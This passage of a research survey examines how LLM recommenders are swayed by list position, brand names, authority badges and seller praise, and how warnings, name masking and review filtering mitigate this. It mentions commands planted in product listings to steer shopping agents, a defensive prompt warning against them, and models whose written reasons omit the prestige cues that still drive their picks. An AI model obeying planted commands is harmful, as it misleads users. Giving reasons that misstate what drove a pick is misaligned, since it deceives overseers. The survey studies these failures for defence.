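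It isn't clear where the leanings come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that mention both an outlet and "journalistic standards", but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite appearing more often than the high-ranked CNN and BBC. Later training can change the leanings considerably. DeepSeek-Llama and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model, yet the spread across news outlets was 4.1 points for DeepSeek-Llama and 19.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-Llama had the wider spread across research venues, so its later training did not weaken every leaning.

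### Positions, badges and prices in a mock shop

A product's position on a web page can sway a model as strongly as reputation can. Allouah and colleagues measured this in ACES, the mock online shop in which they tested badges. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and they told the model that the shopper had no particular requirements. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, assigning positions and badges at random and randomly changing prices, ratings and review counts.

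They then fitted a conditional logit, a statistical model of choice in which product $j$ on page $i$ has an appeal $V_{ij}$ and

$$V_{ij}=\beta^\top x_{ij}+\theta_j,\qquad \Pr(j\text{ chosen on page }i)=\frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{V_{ik}}}$$

The list $x_{ij}$ contains everything the experimenters varied, $\beta$ contains the weights, and $\theta_j$ is the product's remaining appeal. Changing one item in the list by $\Delta z$ multiplies the odds of choosing the product by $e^{\beta_z\Delta z}$. The table applies this to a product the model initially chooses 10% of the time. The row and price figures follow from the published weights.

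| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving to the top row helped a product far more than a 10% discount. The move offset a price increase of roughly 100% with either model, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The retailer's badge had a much larger effect on Gemini's choices, offsetting a price increase of 138%.

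Favouring the top row could be sensible, since real shops often put the most relevant products first. The column preferences are harder to explain this way. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time.

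These leanings can lead shoppers to pay more or get a worse product. In tests with otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 did not pick the cheapest one in 9.3% of trials when it cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 4 did not pick the best-rated one in 28.7% of trials when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. In some of these errors the model failed to detect the difference, but in others it identified the better product and still picked another.

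Allouah and colleagues also told the models to ignore position. This did not significantly change the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it weakened the preference for the top row but strengthened the preference for the third column. When they added an instruction to prioritise price, the weight on price more than tripled for all three models and the badge lost nearly all its influence, but some position bias remained. As with the news outlets, telling a model what to value worked better than telling it what to disregard, and this time both instructions concerned the same products.

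Position effects persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page. They can also change with a routine update. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top one. In a later poster covering Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Allouah and colleagues again report position effects that differ between models.

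More reasoning may reduce position bias. The main ACES experiments left out reasoning models, but Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position affects the final choice mostly at lower reasoning effort. In every model that penalised options in the middle of the list, higher effort reduced the penalty. The same shopping agent may therefore show strong or weak position bias, depending on how much computation its operator pays for.

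ACES cannot measure brand bias in the same way. Each product kept its name on every page, so $\theta_j$ combines the effects of the brand, the title, the picture and everything else that did not vary. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models favoured different products, but the experiment does not show whether the name was the reason.

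### Known brands win ties

Chu and Hou isolated the effect of the brand name by giving ten skincare products the same rating, price, review count and ingredients. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The same happened with USB cables and batteries.

When products tie like this, the shopper is no worse off on the stated criteria if the model picks the known brand, and a familiar name may be some evidence of qualities that the listing leaves out. But the unknown sellers receive no recommendations. It matters more to the shopper whether the model still picks the known brand when a rival is better.

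When an invented brand was clearly better across the listed specifications, the models still picked the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials, depending on the type of product. Chu and Hou then gave an invented brand small advantages in a series of paired comparisons. With identical products, it won about 4% to 6% of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, it won 64% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate that an extra 0.075 stars would win half of the comparisons, but they tested no rating advantage between zero and 0.1 stars, so the estimate assumes that the win rate rises in a straight line between those two points.

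Models also varied widely around this average. When the invented brand was rated 0.1 stars higher, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. With Claude, the invented brand's win rate levelled off at 42.5%, so the known brand still won most comparisons even at the largest rating advantage tested.

Chu and Hou also found that product specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, position 6.5% and brand only 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the experimenters varied each factor, so the small share for brand does not show that names hardly matter. Real and invented brands ranked nearly the same when specifications were high or low, but at the medium level the average rank was 1.50 for real brands and 5.62 for invented ones. Authority cues show a similar pattern, in which a large quality gap leaves few close decisions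 for a bias to change.

The models may also penalise unfamiliar names rather than favour famous ones. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small advantage was enough to overcome the gap, and because the size of the gap depended on the famous brand. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 67.3% of comparisons against Duracell batteries and 43.4% against Anker cables. This rules out a blanket refusal to recommend unknown brands, but a mild penalty could still explain part of the result. A test with two real brands, one more famous than the other, would separate the explanations better.

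### What authority claims are worth, and when they stop working

Authority claims gave an invented brand a 73.3% win rate. Chu and Hou estimate the size of this effect by finding the star-rating advantage that produces the same win rate. The brand won 64.3% of the time with 0.1 extra stars and 76.7% with the next larger advantage, so by interpolation the claims were equivalent to about 0.17 extra stars. They were also equivalent to a 15.3% price discount.

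The figure of 0.17 does not apply to every model. With Claude Sonnet, authority claims gave the invented brand a win rate of 55%, higher than it achieved with any star-rating advantage in the experiment.

Chu and Hou next tested the real brand against nine invented ones and varied how many of the nine made authority claims. The real brand never made any.

| Invented brands with authority claims | Real brand picked | Gain for each brand making claims |
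|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 0.802 |
| 3 | 55.0% | 0.150 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 0.041 |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.007 |

The gain is the probability that the model recommends a brand with the claims minus the probability without them. Invented brands without claims received no recommendations when others made claims, so the gain equals each claimant's share of recommendations. A single claimant received 80.2% of recommendations, while nine claimants together received 6.2%, or about 0.7% each.

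Some of the fall from 0.802 to 0.007 is unavoidable, because nine brands sharing the recommendations equally would get only 0.11 each. The rest occurs because the model goes back to recommending the known brand. Each seller still has a reason to make the claims, because a brand without them stops being recommended, but hardly any seller gains when every seller makes them.

The return of the known brand also shows that the models do not simply add up fixed weights for names and claims. If one claimant beats the real brand by 80.2 to 19.8, a conditional logit with fixed weights predicts that the real brand would get 2.7% of recommendations against nine equally attractive claimants, but it got 93.8%. Authority claims helped when they distinguished one product from the rest, but when every rival made them, the models again recommended the familiar brand. An estimate of how much a brand or cue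 affects recommendations may therefore hold only for pools similar to those in the experiment.

### The missing cue-free baseline

Experiments on persuasive wording can use the original product description as a baseline, because it shows what a model would choose without the added wording. *Bias Beware* (2025) tested five models on invented coffee machines, cameras and books, rewriting one product's description at a time and comparing the recommendations with those for the original text. For coffee machines and cameras, claims of popularity and mentions of discounts made products more visible in the recommendations, while claims of scarcity and exclusivity made them less visible.

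Preference bias is already present in the original prompt, since a Fitbit listing names the brand before an experimenter adds anything. In a test of authority cues, the "clean" pool therefore lacks only the added cue, and clean accuracy still includes the effect of any brand the model favours.

Brand preference is harder to train away than a bias triggered by a cue in the prompt. If training teaches the model to answer a prompt with a cue as it would answer the same prompt without one, the answer it learns to copy already reflects the brands it favours. To get a comparison without the brand's influence, a developer has to mask or swap the brand names.

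Swapping works as follows. Suppose that two coats, 1 and 2, carry the names of makers $a$ and $b$. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the recommender picks maker $a$ when its name is on coat 1, and $p_2$ the probability that it picks maker $a$ after the names trade places. The effect of the name is

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

If only the coats matter, the recommender picks coat 1 equally often in both cases, so $p_2=1-p_1$ and the effect is zero. If it picks maker $a$ 95% of the time on the better coat and 40% on the worse one, the effect is 17.5 percentage points. The experimenter also has to average over the order in which the coats are presented, because a preference for the first option could distort the result.

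Swapping names can create a false listing. If an experimenter puts one phone maker's name on a rival's well-known handset, the model may reject the phone because the name and handset don't match. The method therefore suits invented products and little-known articles better than famous ones. Even with these, a large difference in quality can hide the bias.

Position bias is easier to handle than brand or source bias because shuffling a list doesn't make any statement about a product false. Every list has an order, but a developer can compare the model's picks across many orders and penalise the model when its picks change.

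GRPO provides no training signal when all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward. This happens if all ten skincare products count as correct picks, or if the developer rewards picks of less familiar brands but the model never makes one, as it never did in the 670 trials. To avoid this, the developer would need to give the known brand a worse product often enough for the model to produce both right and wrong answers.

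Masking names avoids creating false listings, but the recommender may still identify the source from the text's style or a distinctive product feature. Masking also removes useful information when the user has asked for a particular brand, or when the name indicates something about quality that the rest of the listing does not.

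## When an endorsement is evidence and when it is not

A developer who hides brand names, or trains a model to disregard praise, assumes that names and praise should not affect the pick. The case for that assumption has three premises:

1. The recommender should pick the option that best serves the user's request.
2. A cue does not change how well an option serves the request.
3. The recommender can judge directly how well each option serves the request.

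If all three conditions hold, a cue should never change the pick. They hold for the mountaineer's praise of coat B, because the praise does not change the coat and the listings already show that A is better.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but prestige is sometimes part of the request. Someone buying a gift may want a label the recipient will recognise.

The second premise is true of most endorsements, but a cue can be good evidence of quality without changing it. A laboratory's rain test, for example, doesn't change the coat, but it does change what the recommender has reason to believe about the coat. The premise is false for cues that include a lower price or an added qualification.

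The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. If the recommender already knew which option was best, nobody's opinion could improve its pick. In the recruitment test by Tang and colleagues, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the best candidate in only 64.5% of the clean pools. Advice from a recruiter who could spot that candidate 80% of the time would have been worth following. Ordinary listings make direct judgement even harder because they leave out information.

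### How reliable a source has to be

Suppose the recommender is choosing between coats A and B, one of which serves the shopper better. From the listings alone, it is 70% sure that A is the better one. A source then favours B. Write $p$ for the recommender's confidence in A and $r$ for the source's reliability, the probability that its claim is correct. The source can favour B because A is better and the source is wrong, which has probability $p(1-r)$, or because B is better and the source is right, which has probability $(1-p)r$. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that A is better:

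$$\Pr(A\text{ better}\mid\text{source favours }B)=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

This is about 61% for a source that is right 60% of the time, or 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), and about 37% for one that is right 80% of the time, or 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24).

| Source is right | Probability that A is better | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | A |
| 60% | 61% | A |
| 70% | 50% | either |
| 80% | 37% | B |
| 90% | 21% | B |

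If both possible mistakes are equally bad, the recommender should switch to B when B has become the more probable of the two:

$$(1-p)r>p(1-r)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r>p$$

The term $-pr$ appears on both sides and cancels, so with two options, the recommender should switch only if the source's reliability $r$ exceeds its own confidence $p$. The third premise of the argument for ignoring cues is the extreme case where $p = 1$, so no fallible source can change the pick.

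*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses this rule to define the correct answers in a benchmark that is also used for training. A source that is right 75% of the time should change a model's answer if the model is 70% sure, but not if it is 80% sure. The benchmark also separates reliability from rank. A senior expert whose audited accuracy is 50% deserves no weight, because that is no better than chance, while an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90% deserves a lot.

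A recommender that ignores a good source is less accurate than it could be. If the recommender is always 70% sure and the source is right 80% of the time, following the source raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. A recommender trained to disregard every endorsement would stay at 70%.

Some philosophers go further and hold that an expert's opinion should replace our own reasons altogether. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, discusses the main argument for this view, which comes from Joseph Raz. He argues that if we give an expert's opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule it, we make mistakes at the expert's rate when we follow it and at our own higher rate when we overrule it, so only complete deference makes us as reliable as the expert. Lackey replies that we do better to follow the expert except when what the expert says is highly doubtful.

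The two-option rule supports Lackey whenever the recommender's confidence varies. Suppose it is 60% sure on half of its requests and 90% sure on the other half, and is right that often. On its own it would be right 75% of the time. Always deferring to a source that is 80% reliable would raise this to 80%, and deferring only on the requests where it was 60% sure would raise it to 85%. Raz's argument depends on there being no other relevant information, but the recommender's own confidence is relevant information.

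The rule depends on that confidence being accurate. A model that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time will reject sources it should follow.

A shift in recommendations is harder to interpret when the recommender draws its answers at random. After a source with 60% reliability favours B, the recommender should still pick A every time, because A is still more likely to be better. If it instead picks each coat as often as it believes that coat to be better, its picks of B will rise from 30% to 39%. The definition of authority bias would count that rise as bias if the cue were irrelevant, but here the recommender updated its belief correctly and then chose poorly. Lackey describes experiments in which people chose in this way. A green light flashed 75% of the time, and people predicted green 75% of the time, a strategy that is right in only 62.5% of cases. Rats always predicted green and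 were right 75% of the time.

The rule also changes when there are more than two options. Take a pool of five in which A has a 70% chance of being best and B has the remaining 30%. Suppose a source names the best option with probability $r$ and, when wrong, names each of the other four equally often. Its vote for B should change the pick if $r$ is above about 37%, because if A is best, a wrong source names B only a quarter of the time. If the other four options instead shared the 30% equally, the threshold would return to 70%.

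### Why a seller's praise is worth so little

Few endorsements come with a reliability figure. What the recommender needs to know is how much more often such praise appears on B when B is the better option:

$$\lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{praise for }B\mid B\text{ better})}{\Pr(\text{praise for }B\mid A\text{ better})}$$

The recommender should change its pick from A if the endorsement's likelihood ratio, $\lambda$, exceeds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the recommender's probability that A is the better option. If $p$ is 70%, the threshold is 2.33. A source that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5, which is too low to change the pick, and one that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, which is high enough.

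Sellers praise good and bad products alike because they want to sell them. Suppose a seller's listing praises coat B 95% of the time when B is the better coat and 90% of the time when it is the worse one. The ratio of these percentages is 1.06, and the praise lowers the probability that A is better from 70% to 68.9%. If every seller praises every coat, the ratio is 1 and the praise gives no evidence about which coat is better. The models tested by Chu and Hou therefore behaved sensibly when they returned to the known brand once all its rivals made authority claims.

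Other statements by the same seller can be much stronger evidence. A temperature rating is specific enough for a buyer to check. An admission that coat B is only water-resistant is also believable, since the seller gains nothing by making it up.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their past record, and their interests and biases. To illustrate the last, he cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

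These percentages limit how much a reader can learn from a report without an unfavourable conclusion. Suppose half of the drugs in each group were good and every unfavourable report concerned a bad one, the most informative case. Such a report would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.11 if it came from a company and about 4.2 if it came from a non-profit. The true gap may be smaller, because companies may choose to sponsor trials of more promising drugs.

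Repeating praise need not make it stronger. Goldman shows this with two sources, $X$ and $Y$, that both assert a claim $H$, such as that coat B is better. Their joint likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{\Pr(X,Y\mid H)}{\Pr(X,Y\mid\neg H)}=\frac{\Pr(X\mid H)}{\Pr(X\mid\neg H)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(Y\mid X,H)}{\Pr(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that the claim is false. If $Y$ is just as likely to repeat $X$ when the claim is false as when it is true, the last fraction equals 1 and $Y$ adds nothing. Twenty shops that paste in the manufacturer's description therefore count as one source, and that source is the manufacturer.

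*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes that this principle holds in general. One possible exception is a shop that chooses carefully which reviewers to quote. Even if the shop never tests a coat, a shopper who doesn't know the reviewer can learn from the shop's choice that someone informed considers that reviewer reliable.

### Sorting the cues in BiasRecBench

Tang and colleagues define a biasing cue as one that changes the model's selection while leaving the option's quality the same. If $U(o\mid q)$ is how well option $o$ serves request $q$, and $\mathcal{T}(o)$ is the option with the cue, they require

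$$U(\mathcal{T}(o)\mid q)\approx U(o\mid q)$$

This is the second premise in mathematical form. Only some of the benchmark's cues satisfy it. The table sorts the cues by what they would mean if true.

| Kind of cue | Examples | Effect on a sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A pledge to save polar bears; a command to select the product; a note that the laboratory runs on solar power | None |
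| Weakly informative | A Google DeepMind affiliation; 12,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub; "Over 100k+ Sold"; "Amazon's Choice"; a job offer from Google | Can decide a close choice |
| Merit-changing | 90% off; two for the price of one; a salary expectation 20% below market; an MIT degree and a leading job at Google | Can make the option better for the user |

The weakly informative cues are reports that other people chose or approved the option. A job offer from Google suggests that another employer assessed the candidate and was impressed. If the candidate is the only source for the offer, though, the claim is little better evidence than a seller's praise.

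The benchmark's labels group these kinds of cue together. Its "marketing" cues include "Only 1 Left in Stock" and the 90% discount. Its "urgency" cues for job candidates include a rival offer, a low salary expectation and a note that the candidate needs no visa sponsorship. When marketing cues lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in shopping from 86% to 68%, some of that drop may have been a reasonable response to price. The benchmark can't separate that response from bias, because it scores products on the attributes in the query, and a discount doesn't supply a missing attribute.

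The clearest conflict with the definition is in recruitment, where the three scoring criteria are academic background, relevant experience and skills. The "brand" cue adds things such as a degree from MIT and a leading position at Google to a weaker candidate's profile. If the candidate had missed only the academic criterion, the profile now appears to meet all three and ties with the supposed best candidate. The job at Google may do the same for a candidate who lacked experience. Either pick would then be reasonable, but the benchmark counts one of them as an error.

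This cue lowered accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o and 10.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly changed it for Gemini 3 Pro, and raised it by 6.5 points for DeepSeek-R1. The two drops could reflect bias, new ties or both. When the weaker candidates missed two criteria instead of one, GPT-4o's accuracy was 98% both with and without the cue, which suggests that the added credentials rarely made up for two missing criteria, though they could still have made up for one.

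Authority cues on papers are grouped in one set, though they would differ in strength as evidence if true. A "Must-Accept" recommendation from three area chairs, who oversee the reviewing at a conference, would be strong evidence about the quality that the benchmark measures through reviewers' scores. An affiliation with MIT would be much weaker evidence.

Tang and colleagues made up these claims, but the recommender isn't told that. A model that treats a false but plausible claim as true makes the wrong pick, but the mistake may come from accepting an unverified statement rather than from giving weight to prestige. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would have to vary how well the pool supports the claim, for example by placing it once in the candidate's own summary and once in a reference from a named employer.

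The benchmark's answer key can also be debatable. In the frying pan example, the query is "stain steel deep frying pan" and the answer key's best product is a 12-inch pan. The only other stainless steel pan has a lid, is 5.5 inches high, and has "deep frying pan" in its name. Without added badges, DeepSeek-R1 picked the 12-inch pan. When the other pan carried "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller" badges, the model switched to it, citing the badges and features useful for deep frying. The benchmark counts the switch as a successful bias, but the shopper who typed that query might well prefer the second pan.

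### Citations, brands, certificates and reviews

If a user asks for highly cited work, the citation count is part of the request. Jinadu and colleagues accept that responding to it would then not be bias, though they did not test such requests. In their audit, they call the changes in the models' picks bias because the models responded to prestige when the request was for relevant content, and did not tell the user. For a request for highly cited work, exchanging two papers' citation counts should change the pick, so a perfect robustness rate would be a sign of failure. Exchanging only the authors' h-indices should still not change it.

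The request that Jinadu and colleagues used is less clear-cut. Their neutral prompt asked for the paper that "best addresses the query", and the models saw the title, abstract and metadata. An abstract usually shows whether a paper is on the right topic, but not whether its experiments are sound. A selective venue is some evidence of soundness, since reviewers there have read the whole paper. If the user cares about soundness as well as topic, it is reasonable to give the venue a little weight. Jinadu and colleagues expect that models might show less bias if they could read the full text.

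Brand names raise the same issue of hidden quality. A listing can't show whether a coat's seams will hold for five years, so the maker's earlier coats may be the best available guide. Goldman considers an expert's past record perhaps the best evidence a layperson can have about them, because anyone can easily check later some claims that only an expert can assess today. His example is a predicted eclipse. Seams are similar, since every owner eventually finds out whether they held.

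A brand's record supports only claims about similar products, so a reputation for good ropes is weak evidence about its coats. A model that has read a great deal about a brand may have learned only that it is famous, not that it has a good record. One way to check whether a recommender uses the name as evidence of durability is to add the share of each maker's coats that failed within five years to the listing. The name should then lose most of its influence. If the recommender still favours the famous maker by the same amount, it was not using the name as evidence of durability.

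A safety certificate is stronger evidence when its issuer is reliable and the certificate is hard to fake. Suppose a recommender considers an unfamiliar electric heater 80% likely to be safe, and a testing body certifies 90% of safe heaters and 5% of unsafe ones. A certificate that the recommender has verified with the issuer raises the probability to almost 99%. If the recommender sees only a badge in the seller's text, and 60% of unsafe heaters carry a copied badge, the probability rises only to 86%. One of BiasRecBench's planted commands is similarly weak evidence, because it describes a product as the "only verified authentic item" without saying who verified it.

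With safety, one of the two possible mistakes is also worse than the other. If wrongly picking an uncertified heater does nine times as much harm as wrongly passing it over, the recommender should pick the certified one unless it is more than 90% sure that the uncertified one is better. A certificate can therefore justify a switch even when the uncertified heater is still probably better.

An honest expert review is the hardest case for the view that cues should never count. How much the review adds depends on what the reviewer knew. If someone reviewing a coat only read the specifications that the recommender also has, the review may add nothing, and counting both would use the same evidence twice. The review still helps if the reviewer understands those specifications better than the model does. If the reviewer wore the coat in the rain for a month, the review adds information that the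 listing lacks.

Lackey argues that people should treat experts as advisers, whose word they consider along with everything else they know, much as jurors weigh the testimony of experts from both sides. An adviser should also be able to give reasons. Shoppers need a reviewer's reasons because the reviewer may want different things from a coat than they do. A reviewer who prefers coat B because it is lighter may be honest, expert and right about the weight, but the lower weight is no reason for a shopper who asked for a waterproof coat to pick it.

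## Warnings, filtered inputs and fine-tuning on examples

A developer who wants a recommender to disregard the mountaineer's praise but use the laboratory's rain test can add a warning to the prompt, edit the listings before the model reads them, or fine-tune the model on examples of good choices. Only fine-tuning changes the model itself. With the other two methods, the model's biases remain and can affect its recommendations again as soon as someone leaves out the warning or the filter misses a name.

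### Warnings in the prompt

A warning becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an instruction to disregard praise can make the model less likely to recommend a praised product. Tang and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4o that covered popularity, authority, brands, list position, planted commands and irrelevant details. The part on authority tells the model to check the facts itself and adds that "fancy titles and citations can be misleading".

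The table shows how many points each cue lowered GPT-4o's accuracy and how often the model's pick stayed the same, first without the warning and then with it.

| Domain and cue | Accuracy lost to the cue | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, authority | 10.0 → 3.5 | 86.0% → 96.5% |
| Papers, bandwagon | 8.0 → 4.5 | 92.0% → 95.5% |
| Shopping, authority | 8.5 → 4.5 | 91.5% → 95.5% |
| Shopping, bandwagon | 19.5 → 8.5 | 80.5% → 91.5% |
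| Recruitment, authority | 8.5 → 2.0 | 86.0% → 97.0% |
| Recruitment, brand | 10.0 → 1.0 | 89.0% → 98.0% |

The warning reduced the loss in every row. On papers, it cut the share of picks changed by the authority cue from 14% to 3.5%. All of the remaining changes were from the best paper to the endorsed one.

These results do not show whether the warning made GPT-4o a better recommender. Tang and colleagues report the accuracy lost to each cue but not the accuracies themselves, so a warning that lowered clean and cued accuracy equally would look just as good. The warning also names the kinds of cue the test contains, and the test always attaches the cue to a worse option, so a model that avoided every endorsed paper would do well. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, where some of the suggested verdicts were right, a similar instruction prevented harmful flips but also more than halved the corrections.

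One of the results for planted commands cannot be right as reported. In recruitment with the warning, the command changed 8.5% of picks, and the share of picks going to the candidate with the command rose by 8.5 points. Every changed pick must therefore have gone to that candidate, so accuracy could not have risen, but the paper reports a rise of half a point.

To protect against planted commands, the warning tells the model not to treat "instructions, system messages, or policies as inherently binding". Taken literally, this also applies to the shop's legitimate instructions and the warning itself, so the model might ignore them.

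Instructions had less effect in Jinadu and colleagues' audit of paper recommendations. The mild instruction told models to judge papers only on technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to ignore author fame, institutional prestige, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one, headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", also told models to ignore publication venues and to judge solely from the abstract. When the credentials of high- and low-prestige papers were swapped, the flip rate was 44.2% with the neutral prompt, 41.9% with the mild instruction and 31.4% with the strong one.

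The small average effect of the mild instruction hides opposite effects in different models.

| Model | Flip rate, neutral prompt | Flip rate, mild instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 65.2% |
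| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8% | 32.4% |

The mild instruction raised the flip rate by 3.9 points across the three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The rise was statistically significant for the three together (p = 0.02) but not for any one of them. The strong instruction lowered the flip rate in all eight models.

The mild instruction may have backfired because it leaves out the venue, which had the largest weight of any credential in the audit's pilot. A model told to judge methodology from an abstract could rely more on the venue, because abstracts contain little about methodology. Adding only the word "venues" to the mild instruction would test this. The instruction may also have made the model's choices more random. If a model used citation counts to decide between similar papers, telling it to ignore them could leave it choosing almost at random, which would raise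 the flip rate even though prestige mattered less. The audit ran each prompt only once, so its flip rates do not distinguish these explanations.

Randomness also complicates the results for inflated credentials. Boosting a paper's credentials changed 21.8% of recommendations with the neutral prompt and 21.0% with the strong instruction. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help against swapped credentials but not against inflated ones. However, if most of the changes under boosting come from randomness, no instruction about prestige could remove them. If rerunning the same prompt changed 20% of recommendations, for example, the strong instruction would have cut the changes above that level under swapped credentials from about 24 percentage points to 11, a proportionally larger reduction than the raw rates suggest.

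### Written reasons and actual picks

The models in the audit also justified each recommendation in two or three sentences, which Jinadu and colleagues searched for references to authority.

| Instruction | Justifications that mention authority | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

With the strong instruction, mentions fell by 24.0 points and flips by only 12.9. The mild instruction removed more than half of the mentions but hardly any of the flips, so it would have looked successful to someone who checked only the written reasons.

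The instructions partly explain this gap between words and behaviour. The mild one is to justify the pick "focusing only on technical merit", and the strong one is to justify it based exclusively on the research in the abstract. A model can comply by leaving out the prestige words, whatever determined its pick. The prompts also require the paper's number before the justification, so a model that answers in that order makes its pick before writing the reasons, and the reasons cannot have influenced it.

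One percentage counts words and the other counts changed picks, some of which are random, so the 11.1-point difference between the two falls does not measure hidden bias. The word search also counted terms such as "recent" and "impactful", which do not necessarily refer to prestige. Differences between models are another reason to be cautious about written justifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned authority in 17.5% of its justifications and GPT-5.4 in 8.3%, though their overall flip rates were close, at 24.8% and 22.4%.

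Studies of race and gender bias in hiring have found similar problems with warnings. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions eliminated the bias in simple tests. When the experimenters added a company's name, location and description of its culture, differences in interview rates of up to 15% appeared despite the same instructions. Having the models reason before answering removed the bias, except when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a request for reasons and a statement encouraging diversity, and neither consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons did make models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. A warning tested on short, simple prompts may therefore fail in a real shop, and it may also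 change the model's choices in other ways.

### Hiding names and metadata

A filter removes the cue before it reaches the recommender. Software can replace a coat maker's name with "Maker 1" or delete the citation counts from a list of papers. This gives a stronger guarantee than a warning, because a model cannot respond to a name that is not in its input. The known brand always won among Chu and Hou's ten otherwise identical skincare products, but with the names removed, only position or chance could decide between them.

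Ordinary listings differ in more than their names, so hiding the names may leave some of the bias. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let twelve models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and choose from up to ten results at a time. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others in all three categories.

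They then compared items that differed by one requirement, counting only cases where a model selected exactly one. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, the models selected the worse item 68% of the time at the median. They did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral.

Song and colleagues tested how much the names contributed by hiding them, along with the web addresses, in the same lists of results. The preference weakened, then grew again when they restored the information. They also put favoured and avoided websites' labels on the same items, and in every model and domain the items did better with the favoured label. The names therefore have an effect of their own, but the rest of a listing can also make a model favour or avoid it. In the news experiment by Khan and colleagues,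 part of the skew against right-leaning articles likewise remained after the outlets' names were removed.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) warns that removing names from résumés may not be enough to prevent bias. An OpenAI privacy filter found every Japanese candidate's name in the paper's test prompts, but in earlier work, hobbies and references to languages introduced bias even after names had been removed.

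Tests of such filters can also show bias where there is none. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models made 41,717 comparisons between résumés. When the models could not call a tie, one group appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of another. The paper attributes that ratio to the format and position of the résumés rather than genuine bias. A developer who evaluates a mask this way should allow ties and reverse the order of each pair.

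Hiding names also discards evidence, such as a maker's track record or a venue's selectivity, and stops the recommender from following a request for a particular brand. Khan and colleagues suggest letting users control which sources a model relies on, which would be impossible if the model could not distinguish between them.

Replacing a name with facts may work better than deleting it. Song and colleagues found that a model can fall back on its preconceptions about a source when information is missing. Supplying that information reduced the source preference, as did a prompt that countered the preconceptions. For a coat, the missing information might be the failure rate of the maker's earlier coats.

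### Merging reviews into claims

Praise in customer reviews needs another kind of filter because there is no single field to delete. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) built one, called Sieve, in *ANTIDOTE*. They collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In a sample from four product categories, about 20% of the review text described a concrete attribute of the product, delivery or service. Much of the rest was generic praise.

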